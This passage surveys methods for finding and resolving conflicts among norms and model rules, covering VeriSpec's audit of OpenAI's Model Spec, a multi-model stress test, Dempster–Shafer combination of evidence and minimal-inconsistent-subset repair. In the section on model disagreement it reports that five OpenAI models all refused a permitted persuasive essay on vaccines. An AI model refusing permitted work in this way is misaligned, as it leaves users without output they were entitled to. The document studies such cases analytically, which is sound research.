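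But the second rule may not apply. It concerns requests with false premises, and a request to translate a sentence does not assume that the sentence is true. The developer might be translating a quiz or a list of common mistakes. A request to translate "this French sentence" when the sentence is Italian would be a clearer example of a false premise. If the rule covers only what a request assumes, the plain translation satisfies both rules and the reported inconsistency is a false alarm.

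The chain of command gives another reason to doubt this case. Both rules are at user level, so an explicit instruction from a developer can override either. A developer who asks for the translation and nothing else has arguably overridden the rule about false premises. The researchers do not discuss this possibility in their published explanation of the case. OpenAI had also revised its guidance on false premises in the release they tested, so the wording of that rule was new.

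The slavery case has a similar weakness. The first rule covers "questions about fundamental human rights violations", and a request for a monologue is not obviously a question. If it isn't, the model can write the speech without condemning slavery and break neither rule. If it is, the model might try to satisfy both rules by writing the full speech and adding, outside the story, that slavery is wrong. The researchers treat this as a breach of the second rule. Depending on how broadly "impose" is read, a reader could reply that one sentence after the speech leaves the fiction intact and so imposes nothing on it.

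A different situation would show this conflict better than the published one. Suppose a user is role-playing a conversation with a slaveholder and asks the character whether slavery is wrong. Both rules plainly apply, because the question is about a human rights violation and is part of a creative exercise. The model can't clearly say that slavery is wrong without stepping out of character and interrupting the fiction with its own viewpoint. The two rules therefore probably do conflict, though an explicit instruction to stay in character might still settle the matter, because these are also user-level rules.

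The reassurance case does not fit VeriSpec's own definition. The first rule in the case only permits the model to be polite in this way, so a model that withholds the reassurance violates neither that rule nor the rule against flattery. This is a collision in Hill's sense, between a permission and a prohibition. The case is worth reporting because the rules leave it unclear whether the reassurance is acceptable, but the definition would have to change to include it.

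In the code case, the word "typically" in the second rule allows for code that does not run. The model could leave the syntax error in place and point it out in one of the explanatory comments the user asked for. The returned code would not run, but the model would have changed only what it was asked to change.

The conflict over legal omissions is the most convincing of the five. Users cannot override system-level rules. If a law forbids any mention of an omission, complying with it means breaking the rule about telling users of the omission. Refusing to answer at all would not resolve the conflict, because the model would still be omitting something for legal reasons without saying so.

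If the reviewers had rejected the translation and reassurance cases, VeriSpec's precision would have been 3 out of 13, or 23%, which is still much better than 1.4%. Each validated conflict would have cost $18.54 instead of $11.12. The exact precision is less reliable than the comparison, because some verdicts are debatable and 13 reports are too few to predict precision on another document.

### Conflicts VeriSpec may have missed

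VeriSpec's recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the conflicts in the Model Spec. Planting conflicts in it, as in the tests on staff policies, would have allowed a rough estimate.

The reports rarely repeated each other, which suggests that the model missed some conflicts. In five attempts on each unit, it produced only 17 reports, which the researchers merged into 13, so at least nine of the 13 must have appeared in just one report. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard estimate of the chance that the next report will be new, is the share of reports so far whose subject has appeared only once. Here that is at least 9 out of 17, or 53%. The researchers write that the number of distinct reports levelled off at the fifth attempt, but the fifth was also the last, so their data cannot show that a sixth would have found nothing new. Many of the new reports would presumably be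 false alarms, as 8 of the first 13 were.

Some pairs of rules also never appeared together in the model's input. Rules at the same level form 27,589 pairs, but the 32 units can contain at most about 7,100 of them, since no unit has more than 26 rules and half have 16 or fewer. Most of the remaining pairs are probably unrelated. The topics seem to capture real connections, because rules that refer to each other in the document were about seven times as likely as random pairs to share a topic. But two conflicting rules on apparently different subjects could still end up in separate units, and such conflicts are also the hardest for a human editor to notice.

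### Finding conflicts through disagreement among models

A different approach is to watch how models behave when values compete. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew random pairs of these values and had language models write requests that force a choice between the two. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs, with no caveats. The final set contained more than 300,000 requests.

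Twelve models from four companies responded to each scenario. Claude 4 Opus then scored every response from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. For a scenario *x* and a group of models *M*, the disagreement is

*D*(*x*, *M*) = max over *v* of SD({*r*_i^*v* : *i* ∈ *M*}),

where *v* is one of the two values, *r*_i^*v* is the score of model *i* on that value and SD is the standard deviation. Two models whose scores are three points apart have a disagreement of 1.5, the threshold that Zhang and colleagues used. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

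To connect disagreement with the Model Spec, the researchers gave three LLM judges the whole document and asked whether responses from five OpenAI models complied with it. They were most interested in scenarios where all five failed, because if five very different responses all break the rules, perhaps no response could follow them. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and 5.1% of those on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. By level of disagreement, the rate rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end.

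This is good evidence that disagreement signals a problem, but weaker evidence that the rules contradict each other. Five failures do not rule out a sixth response that would have complied. In one of the paper's examples, about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one response stressed fairness and another stressed the market. Both broke the rule about taking an objective point of view, but a balanced answer might have followed it. The judges were also unreliable, agreeing with each other only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42), and a response counted as a failure if most of them called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

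The VeriSpec researchers object that disagreement can have causes other than the rules. Models differ in ability and training, and nobody outside OpenAI knows which version of the document shaped which model. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the document, teach unintended behaviour and fail to cover unusual situations.

Models may also handle a defect the same way, so looking for disagreement would miss it. In a possible example from Zhang and colleagues, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, apparently for the sake of factual accuracy, although other rules call for presenting any perspective. The study found this case because it also checked compliance where the models agreed.

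The behavioural method also has an advantage, because it can reveal vague rules as well as incompatible ones. In one scenario, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. Claude 4 Sonnet rated the omissions as a breach of the rules on factual accuracy, while o3, an OpenAI model, found no false statement and rated the response compliant. They differed on whether a selective account counts as inaccurate. VeriSpec is not designed to report this problem, because it concerns the meaning of one rule rather than a conflict between two.

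Testing models' behaviour also shows which problems affect the answers users get. A contradiction that arises only under an unusual secrecy law may matter less than an ambiguous phrase that comes up every day. A method that starts from thousands of values can also reach situations that a model would not generate from reading the rules. The failure rates are dated, however, because they come from the April 2025 version of the Model Spec and OpenAI has since retired all five models from ChatGPT.

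No one has checked the two studies against each other, and their published findings differ. Zhang and colleagues describe frequent tension between the rule to assume that users have good intentions and the rules against providing dangerous information. They argue that when a request could come from either a researcher or an attacker, helping breaks one rule and refusing breaks the other. None of the five inconsistencies VeriSpec found is of this kind. OpenAI may have resolved the conflict in the 16 months between the versions tested, perhaps with the instruction to default to inaction when root rules conflict. Alternatively, VeriSpec may have missed it, or its reviewers might not consider it a contradiction. Running VeriSpec on the April 2025 version would help show which explanation is right.

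## Settling a conflict by votes, confidence or trust in the source

OpenAI can rank the rules in its Model Spec by authority because it wrote all of them, but norms extracted from many people's writing come with no such ranking. To choose between two conflicting norms, a program can count the sources on each side, rely on a classifier's confidence or give more weight to more trusted sources. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a system that learns social norms from simple English sentences. It treats each statement of a norm as evidence and adds up the evidence when statements disagree.

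### One record per behaviour and context

The system keeps one record for each combination of a behaviour and a context, such as eating on a bus. Each record has slots for deontic status (obligatory, optional or forbidden) and frequency, on a five-step scale from "never" to "continuously". A sentence with "should" or "must" counts as evidence that the behaviour is obligatory, "can" or "may" that it is optional, and "should not", "cannot" or "do not" that it is forbidden.

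Recording an act's status separately from its frequency prevents one kind of false alarm. "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal" fill different slots of the same record, so they don't conflict. NormBank's labels can't express this distinction.

The system finds conflicts with a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammar and meaning, rather than with an NLI model. It flags a conflict when the parser gives two sentences the same behaviour and context but different statuses.

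### Dempster's rule

Olson and Forbus combine the evidence using Dempster–Shafer theory. In ordinary probability, if 0.8 goes to "obligatory", the other 0.2 must go to "optional" or "forbidden". Dempster–Shafer theory allows the 0.2 to stay uncommitted, supporting no particular status. This suits testimony, because learning that a speaker is unreliable removes a reason to believe the statement without giving a reason to believe its opposite.

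Dempster's rule combines two sources. If *m*₁(*a*) is the weight that the first source gives to a set of statuses *a*, and *m*₂(*b*) is the weight that the second gives to *b*, the combined weight of a set *c* is

*m*(*c*) = Σ *m*₁(*a*) *m*₂(*b*) / (1 − *K*),

where the sum covers every *a* and *b* whose overlap is exactly *c*. *K* is the conflict, the total of the products for which *a* and *b* have no status in common.

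Suppose one source puts 0.8 on "obligatory", another puts 0.6 on "forbidden", and both leave the rest uncommitted. The table shows the four products.

| | Forbidden (0.6) | Uncommitted (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| **Obligatory (0.8)** | Conflict: 0.48 | Obligatory: 0.32 |
| **Uncommitted (0.2)** | Forbidden: 0.12 | Uncommitted: 0.08 |

The rule discards the conflict of 0.48 and divides the other three products by the remaining 0.52. This gives about 0.62 for "obligatory", 0.23 for "forbidden" and 0.15 uncommitted. Support for "obligatory" therefore ranges from 0.62, counting only the evidence directly in its favour, to 0.77, which adds all the uncommitted evidence.

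Olson and Forbus give every sentence a weight of 0.9, whoever the speaker is, and leave 0.1 uncommitted. The system accepts a status if the midpoint of its range is at least 0.9. In their example, a bus driver and a sign say that you can eat on the bus, two friends tell you not to, and a stranger says that you should. "Optional" and "forbidden" each end up with about 0.48, so the system accepts neither.

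With equal weights, the rule works much like a majority vote, except that the result depends on the size of the lead rather than the share of the vote. If 51 sentences forbid an action and 50 call it optional, "forbidden" gets about 0.91 and the system accepts it, though a lead of one sentence in 101 is hardly evidence of a consensus.

### The test and the 2025 thesis

Olson and Forbus tested the system on 235 sentences, 100 of which contained a norm or a frequency. They wrote some of these 100 and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. The other 135 contained neither, such as "Karli yelled in the library." The system built a record from all 100 sentences in the first group and, wrongly, from 4 in the second. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned.

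The perfect score shows that the system can store and retrieve norms, but not that it settles conflicts well. The questions covered the same sentences the system had learned from. Where sentences disagreed, the researchers accepted a broader status as the right answer, so they didn't have to choose between the sentences. For "You can eat in the kitchen" and "You should eat in the kitchen", the right answer was that eating there is permissible, which both sentences support.

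Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, gives speakers different weights. In one example, a visitor to an island wants to know whether shoes are required in public. A friend who lives there, chatting freely in a library, says they aren't. A barista whose boss has just scolded him yells at a customer to put shoes on. Olson gives the friend's statement a weight of 0.9 and the barista's 0.3. Combining them with Dempster's rule gives 0.86 to shoes not being obligatory and 0.04 to their being obligatory, with 0.10 left uncommitted. The friend's remark leaves open whether shoes are optional or forbidden, and the theory can assign weight to those two possibilities together without dividing it between them.

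Olson chose the two weights for the example. In general, he proposes that listeners judge a speaker's honesty by how often they themselves would say what they really think in the same situation, but he acknowledges that an AI system starts without the experience needed to make this judgment. Such a weight also measures only whether people mean what they say, so someone who sincerely holds a terrible norm can still receive a high weight.

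Olson addresses that problem by ranking sources. His system has seven moral axioms, including prohibitions on harming people and lying and a duty to help, and these outrank anything people tell it. He tested them by reversing norms from psychologists' questionnaires, so that the system was told to hit people, for example. Without the axioms, it accepted all 34 reversed moral norms. With them, it gave the right verdict on 28, including all 27 reversed prohibitions but only 1 of the 7 norms that went against the duty to help. It still learned 74 of 75 reversed conventions, such as eating with your fingers, so the axioms did not stop it from adapting to harmless customs.

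The ranking leaves the hardest choices to whoever writes the axioms. Olson recognises this objection and replies that a few very abstract axioms depend less on any one society's outlook. But he points out that even the axiom against harm is not simple, since surgeons cut into willing patients.

### Copies that count as witnesses

Dempster's rule assumes that the sources are independent. If a program finds one statement with a weight of 0.6 in three places and counts it three times, the combined weight is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

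Counting a repeated statement more than once can reverse a result. In the worked example, the source with 0.8 on "obligatory" beat the source with 0.6 on "forbidden". If the second statement appears three times, "forbidden" gets about 0.75 and "obligatory" about 0.20, although there is no new evidence. A simple vote has the same weakness, since a one-to-one tie becomes three to one.

Norms from the web easily break the assumption of independence. Many sites may copy one advice column, and a language model may have produced several paraphrases of one answer. Removing duplicates catches exact copies but can miss rewordings. It also merges matching norms that different people wrote independently, though their agreement is evidence. A program that relies on votes should therefore record how many independent authors stated a norm before it deletes the duplicates.

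Other ways of combining evidence reduce the problem but don't remove it. *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (2018) describes a "cautious rule" for sources that may not be independent. Under this rule, three copies of a 0.6 statement stay at 0.6, but so do three independent 0.6 statements that agree. Averaging the sources in the worked example favours "obligatory" by 0.40 to 0.30, but with three copies of the second statement it favours "forbidden" by 0.45 to 0.20.

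Olson's thesis modifies Dempster's rule so that counting the same utterance twice has no effect. Repeating a norm on a new occasion still adds weight, and Olson notes that one person could flood the system this way. He suggests using only each speaker's latest statement. That would help if the program knew who was speaking, but a text copied under ten names would still look like ten speakers.

Repetition can also sway LLM judges. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open-weight language models on conflicting factual claims. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference.

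Some objections to Dempster's rule remain even when the sources really are independent. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) rejects the rule partly because, when two sources agree on how biased a coin is, the rule can make the coin seem much more biased than either source indicated. The same could happen with surveys about norms. If two surveys each find that 60% of a town disapproves of something, the best estimate is still about 60%, but a program that entered each result as a weight of 0.6 and combined them with Dempster's rule would get 0.84.

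### When the sources flatly disagree

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* gives the numbers for his example, which are easy to apply to norms. Suppose one source assigns 0.9 to "obligatory" and 0.1 to "optional", while another assigns 0.9 to "forbidden" and 0.1 to "optional". The conflict is 0.99. Because "optional" is the only status both sources support, the rule assigns it a belief of 1, even though each source gave it only 0.1.

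A defender of Dempster's rule can reply that each source gave zero weight to the status the other favoured. If both were right to rule those statuses out, "optional" is the only one left. *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (2013) derives the rule from explicit assumptions, so the dispute is partly about when those assumptions hold. Olson and Forbus avoid the extreme case by always leaving 0.1 of the weight uncommitted, so no single statement can rule out a status.

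Their system still hides a great deal of conflict. For the five statements about eating on the bus, *K* is about 0.998, so the final figures come from the remaining 0.2% of the weight. The uncommitted share falls from 10% after the first statement to about 0.5% after all five. Judged by this share alone, a program would seem much better informed after the five statements, even though the people who made them disagree.

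Other rules keep the conflict visible. Yager's rule adds it to the uncommitted weight, which in the worked example gives 0.32 for "obligatory", 0.12 for "forbidden" and 0.56 uncommitted. The rule of Dubois and Prade would assign the conflicting weight of 0.48 to "obligatory or forbidden", which shows that the sources disagree between those two. For a program that looks for contradictions between norms, either result is more useful than a single winning label with a weight of 0.62.

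The 0.62 is also not a 62% chance that the action is obligatory. *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory* (Brodzik and Enders, 2011) describes a class of cases in which the rule's output matches ordinary probabilities only if the conflict is zero.

Zadeh and Ralescu (2013), in *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, set a condition that would rule out combining the two sources in the worked example. They treat the sources as two columns in a table of individuals, and allow them to be combined only if the columns can be filled in without a contradiction in any row. With 100 rows, the first column would contain "obligatory" 80 times and the second "forbidden" 60 times, so at least 40 rows would contain both. Any two opposed statements in Olson and Forbus's system also fail this test, because each has a weight of 0.9.

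A common precaution is to reject the combined result if the conflict exceeds some threshold. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that any threshold is arbitrary. With a threshold of 0.70, for example, a program would accept a result with a conflict of 0.6999 and reject one with a conflict of 0.7001. The objection is weaker if crossing the threshold only sends the pair to a reviewer.

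### What each method measures

| Method | What it measures | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | How many of the collected statements support each norm | Some statements are copies, or the sources share a bias |
| Classifier confidence | How strongly a model associates the pair with "contradiction" | A program uses it to choose between the two norms |
| Source reliability | How honest or accurate a source has been | Nobody knows the right answers, or the source is unreliable on this subject |

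Classifier confidence is the easiest of the three to misuse. If an NLI model gives "You should tip" and "You should not tip" a contradiction probability of 0.98, that is a reason to think the two norms conflict, but not a reason to prefer either one.

Confidence can help choose a side only if something else has already established which text to trust. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026) checks a language model's factual answers against a source document. It converts an entailment probability *e* into 10*e* observations for the answer and a contradiction probability *c* into 10*c* observations against it, while a neutral verdict adds only uncertainty. A contradiction probability of 0.90 therefore counts as nine observations against the answer, which makes sense because the document is the standard. If two norms had equal standing,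 the same calculation would count nine observations against whichever one the program happened to treat as the answer.

Taking source reliability into account can correct a mistaken majority. In an example from *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026), a majority vote on a personal fact gave the wrong answer because three sources were biased. Methods that had learned each source's reliability gave the right answer. The researchers selected this example partly because one of those methods had succeeded, so it doesn't show how often such corrections happen.

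Learning how reliable a source is also requires known correct answers. A program can compare a diary with an objective log, but it has no log of which moral norms are correct. It could check, for example with a survey, whether a source accurately reports what a community accepts. Passing that check would show that the source is reliable about local opinion, but it wouldn't show whether people should follow the norm.

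Asking a language model to pick the better source is risky. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no tested model consistently picked the right source when factual claims conflicted. Llama models tended to pick the first source, and GPT-4o often picked the last. Current models may do better, but a developer can easily check for this order bias by swapping the two norms.

### What a majority rule does to minority norms

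Deleting the minority norm can be a mistake even when most people do hold the other one. For example, most people may think eating meat is fine, but a program that is supposed to know what vegetarians believe needs the norm against it.

Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022), in *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, measured what happens when a model's training data contains only one side of a conflict. They started with Moral Stories, a dataset that pairs each norm with one action that follows it and one that breaks it. They then used a language model to generate two alternatives to each norm, one opposed to it and one that made the action optional. For "Not tipping your server is rude", the alternatives were "You should not tip your server" and "It is okay to tip your server". In a sample of 200 generated norms, annotators judged about 95% correct.

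Classifiers then predicted whether an action was moral according to a given norm. The table gives the percentage accuracy of ALBERT, the best of the seven models. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Norms in the training data | Original norms | Opposed norms | Optional norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 94.2 | 45.5 | 54.4 |
| Opposed only | 27.8 | 93.0 | 55.9 |
| All three | 90.8 | 88.1 | 99.6 |

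The model trained only on the original norms scored slightly below chance on the opposed ones, and the other models scored lower still, down to 19.4%. Every input included the norm, so the failures were not due to missing information. The models seem to have learned which actions the original norms approve of and applied those verdicts even when the input contained the opposite norm.

Training on all three sets raised ALBERT's accuracy on the opposed norms by almost 43 points and lowered its accuracy on the original ones by 3.4 points. Contradictory norms therefore did little harm as long as each example stated which norm applied.

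Kiehne and colleagues did not test a majority vote. If a vote always favoured the original norms, however, the model would be trained on the data in the first row. They acknowledge that their opposed norms are synthetic. Real minorities disagree with the majority on some subjects and share its norms on most others, so their norms might be easier or harder for a model to learn than the synthetic ones. The classifiers are also far smaller than current language models, which may follow an unfamiliar norm more readily when a prompt states it.

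### Keeping both norms, or asking a person

A program can keep both sides of a conflict and record who holds each norm and where it applies, unless the developer needs a single consistent set, which may mean deleting some norms. Olson's implementation stores each speaker's statements separately and combines them only when someone asks about a group, so it can report what one islander thinks about shoes as well as what the islanders think overall. The group answer is less reliable because the system treats members who have said nothing as agreeing with those who have spoken. Olson warns that this could lead to prejudice.

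Sometimes one person's norm should prevail however many people disagree. Olson and a colleague built SocialBot, a chatbot that learns what people like and whether it may tell others. It follows the wishes of the person whose information it is, and if that person's instructions conflict, a later one generally overrides an earlier one. The bot responded correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, although the researchers generated these from templates and all of them concerned sharing a preference. Favouring the latest statement makes sense when one person has changed their mind, but it would be a poor way to choose between two strangers' norms, since the more recent one has no special authority.

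If the two norms have the same scope and a program has to act on one of them, a person should usually decide. Olson suggests something similar, where the system gives reasons for and against an action and a human makes the final judgment. The person deciding needs to see the source passages, the number of independent authors on each side and the amount of conflict, because a combined score of 0.62 for "obligatory" could come from one moderately confident source that nobody disputes or from two confident sources that contradict each other.

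## From pairs to whole sets: removing the fewest statements

Some conflicts involve three or more norms, and a program that compares norms in pairs can miss them. For example, a person can follow any two of "Do not lie to a friend", "Do not say hurtful things to a friend" and "Always answer a friend's question", but not always all three. If a friend asks about a bad painting they made, a truthful answer satisfies the first and third norms, flattery satisfies the second and third, and silence satisfies the first and second. No response satisfies all three, unless a kind but evasive remark counts as an answer.

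Checking every group of three would not be enough either. Suppose five guests must sit at four tables, and ten rules each keep one pair of guests apart. Any nine of the rules are compatible, because the two guests without a rule can share a table, but no seating plan satisfies all ten. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses an equivalent puzzle to prove that a set can be inconsistent even if every pair in it is consistent. The paper, now titled *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, is about factual claims, not moral norms.

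Conflicts as large as the one in the seating example are probably rare among real norms. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, tested 233 social, legal and ethical rules for nine systems, such as care robots. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and others had written the rules in a restricted language that a logic program can check. The program found 20 conflicts that arise only in particular situations, and each involved two or three rules. The writers had missed these conflicts when they reviewed the rules by hand.

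### Finding a minimal inconsistent subset

A minimal inconsistent subset is a group of statements that cannot all hold at once, although any smaller group taken from it can. The three norms about friends are one example. If "Repay your debts" were added, the group would still be inconsistent but no longer minimal.

He and colleagues find such subsets with QuickXplain, an algorithm from 2004. An LLM judge reads a group of statements and answers "consistent" or "inconsistent", and the algorithm uses each answer to choose the next group. With the four norms above, it could work like this:

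1. The judge finds all four norms inconsistent. The algorithm splits them into two halves, with the norms on lying and debts in one and the norms on hurtful remarks and answering in the other.
2. The judge finds the second half consistent by itself, so the conflict needs something from the first half.
3. The algorithm adds the norm on debts to the second half. The group is still consistent, so the norm on lying must be part of the conflict.
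4. The algorithm replaces the norm on debts with the norm on lying. The group is now inconsistent, so the conflict does not need the norm on debts.
5. The algorithm tests the second half in the same way and finds that the conflict disappears without either of its norms. It reports the three norms about friends.

Halving the set saves a lot of calls. A collection of 100 statements has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. QuickXplain needs on the order of *k* log *N* calls to find a conflict of *k* statements among *N*. He and colleagues also prove that, if a set contains a single hidden conflict, no method can be sure of identifying it with fewer than

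log₂ [*N*! / (*k*!(*N* − *k*)!)]

calls, rounded up. That is 18 calls for a conflict of three statements among 100. QuickXplain needs somewhat more, and a collection with many conflicts needs a new search for each, but the total can still be far below the number of pairs. The calls are longer, however, because many of them contain a large part of the collection.

The guarantees assume that the judge is always right. One wrong answer can send the search into the wrong half. If a judge were right 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would answer 12 questions in a row correctly only 54% of the time. Repeating each question and taking the majority answer would help if the errors were independent, but He and colleagues acknowledge that a model may make the same mistake each time.

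For moral norms, the prompt would also need to ask for a situation in which they clash. Otherwise, the three norms about friends might seem consistent, because people could obey them all in a world where nobody paints badly.

### Choosing what to remove

To make a collection consistent by deleting statements, a program has to remove at least one from every minimal inconsistent subset. The removed statements form a hitting set, and the aim is to find the smallest one. If the subsets are {*a*, *b*, *c*} and {*a*, *d*, *e*}, removing *a* is enough.

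Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. He and colleagues therefore use a greedy method that repeatedly removes the statement involved in the most remaining conflicts. For *m* conflicts, it removes at most 1 + ln *m* times the minimum number of statements, or about 3.3 times the minimum for ten conflicts.

The tests made little use of this step. The algorithm can divide a collection into overlapping groups, find one conflict in each inconsistent group and compare those conflicts. In the tests, however, it treated the whole collection as one group, so it found one conflict per round and removed one of its statements. With the two subsets above, it might remove *b* in the first round and *d* in the second, although removing *a* alone would have resolved both conflicts.

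### Results on factual claims

He and colleagues tested the method on groups of 30 statements from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset. Each group had 24 to 28 compatible statements and 2 to 6 planted contradictions. The comparison method gave the same model all 30 statements in one request and asked for a set that could all be true. Both methods used a single call per question, without majority voting.

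In the table, precision is the share of kept claims that belong to the correct consistent set, and recall is the share of that set that the method kept. These measures differ from the precision and recall of flags.

| Model | Precision, one request | Precision, search | Recall, one request | Recall, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.4% | 97.5% |
| Claude 4 | 95.6% | 93.8% | 87.7% | 98.3% |
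| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.0% | 97.3% | 73.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.4% | 95.6% | 92.6% | 99.5% |
| Mistral Large | 95.5% | 96.8% | 60.3% | 97.8% |

The search mainly helps by deleting fewer harmless claims. With a single request, Mistral Large discarded about 40% of the claims it should have kept, and the search reduced this to about 2%. On FEVER, another fact-checking dataset, recall rose from 78–98% to 98–99%. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them examples, did not reliably stop them from deleting too much in a single request.

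These scores overstate how well the search works, because most of the claims did not need to be removed. A program that kept all 30 VitaminC claims would have an F1 between 89% and 97%, depending on the number of contradictions, while the search scored between 96% and 98%. Newer models may also need the search less. In the current version of the paper, a single request to Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the search on FEVER.

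VitaminC also cannot show that the method finds conflicts a pairwise check would miss, because every planted conflict in it is a pair. The first version of the paper included a better test, using made-up statements. Some of its conflicts involved three statements, such as claims that A came before B, B before C, and C before A. On this test, the search had a precision of 66% and a recall of 88%, compared with 52% and 99% for the single request. About a third of the statements the search kept should therefore have been removed. Its F1 was still higher, at 72% against 64%, but this is weak support for using the search on norms.

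### When some statements weigh more than others

Counting deletions treats all statements as equally valuable, whereas an older system called ConCoRD weights them. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD to correct a model's answers to factual questions. For example, the question-answering model Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but also that sparrows do not have feet.

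ConCoRD takes the probability *p* that the model assigns to each answer and uses an NLI model to estimate which answers contradict or entail each other. Accepting an answer multiplies the total score by its odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). Accepting two contradictory answers multiplies the score by 1 − *c*, where *c* is the NLI model's contradiction probability. A weighted MaxSAT solver, which chooses true or false values to best satisfy weighted constraints, then searches for the set of answers with the highest score.

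On yes-or-no questions about animals and other things, this raised the F1 of the smaller of two Macaw models from 83.1% to 91.4%. Surprisingly, relations that people had collected by hand raised it only to 86.2%. Mitchell and colleagues also found that the best NLI model varied between tasks. They tuned the balance between Macaw and the NLI model on questions with known answers, but there are no such answers for moral norms.

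ConCoRD considers only relations between pairs of statements. The sparrow example is a conflict among three statements, any two of which could be true together. An NLI model can detect it from a pair only if the model has already learned that birds have feet or that sparrows are birds. Background knowledge can't reveal the conflict among the norms about friends in the same way, so the system would need a penalty for accepting all three.

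Suppose a program adds that penalty, and a judge gives the three-way conflict a probability of 0.95. The program assigns weights of 0.9 to the norm against lying, 0.8 to the norm against hurtful remarks and 0.6 to the norm on answering. These weights might come from votes, confidence or trust in the source. They correspond to odds of 9, 4 and 1.5, so keeping all three norms scores 9 × 4 × 1.5 × 0.05 = 2.7. The table compares this score with those for dropping one norm, then repeats the comparison with the weight of the norm on answering raised to 0.9.

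| Norm dropped | Score if answering has weight 0.6 | Score if answering has weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 16.2 |
| Always answer | **36** | 36 |
| Do not say hurtful things | 13.5 | **81** |
| Do not lie | 6 | 36 |

The program drops the norm on answering under the first set of weights and the norm against hurtful remarks under the second, although nothing about the latter norm has changed. The result also depends on the judge's confidence. With the first weights and a conflict probability of 0.30, keeping all three norms would score 37.8, so the program would drop none.

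With this formula, the program would drop any norm with a weight below 0.5, even one that conflicts with nothing, because its odds are below 1. That makes sense for an answer that is probably false, but a norm with 40% support may still be worth keeping.

### Deleting a norm or adding an exception

Deletion suits factual claims because at least one claim in every inconsistent set must be false, but norms that clash in one situation may all be worth keeping. Deleting "Always answer a friend's question", for example, would leave the collection with no norm against ignoring a friend who asks when the train leaves.

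Removing the fewest norms could also remove the wrong ones. A general norm such as "Do not lie" applies in many situations, so it is likely to be in many conflicts, and the greedy method removes whichever norm is in the most conflicts. Giving important norms higher weights would reduce this problem, and He and colleagues note that their method can use weights. They also warn that removal can suppress minority evidence.

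Still, deletion is sometimes the right repair. The extraction model may have produced a norm that isn't in the source text, or the norm may be a garbled copy of another one. Some norms are simply bad, and adding an exception would preserve part of the mistake. Deletion also keeps the collection short, whereas someone has to write and justify every exception. A developer who needs a small set of strict rules may reasonably accept the loss of a minor norm.

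If both norms are sound, an exception can remove the clash and leave the rest of each norm in force. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) gives an example from earlier work on care robots. A robot should open the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. If the user is undressed but highly distressed, the robot should open them anyway. Deleting either the duty to obey or the duty to protect privacy would give worse guidance.

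A priority is a broader repair than an exception. "Honesty comes before kindness" would settle the question about the painting, but also every other clash between the two, including a question from a dying friend. An exception can be limited to the case someone has considered.

People who repair rules by hand seem to prefer changing them to deleting them. In the study by Feng and colleagues, 60% of the changes added a rule, 23% refined one, 10% deleted one and 7% merged rules. These figures cover every kind of problem, and more than half were gaps in the rules, which call for additions. A system for monitoring drivers' attention is more informative because it had 8 of the 20 conflicts. Its writers refined nine rules, added six, merged four and deleted two. The rule writers were co-authors of the study but separate from the group that developed the method.

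A language model can help draft the repair. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents a tool that explains a conflict between rules, describes a situation in which it occurs and suggests how to add, combine, modify or remove a rule. In a test with two small groups of experts, both groups resolved all four planted problems with the tool, but each resolved two of four without it within the 25-minute limit. The study is too small to show how much the tool helps, and it did not measure whether the repaired rules were morally better.

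The proofs for the search that He and colleagues use assume that adding statements to an inconsistent set can never make it consistent. This assumption fails for norms with exceptions. *Preferential Multi-Context Systems* (2015) makes the general point that, when conclusions are defeasible, adding knowledge can prevent an inconsistency, as removing it can. For example, the norms about keeping a friend's secrets and reporting danger stop conflicting once someone adds "Safety comes before secrecy." If the program stores that priority as a separate norm, the search may test the other two without it, report a conflict that the priority already resolves, and delete one of them. Including the priority in every query as background would prevent this.
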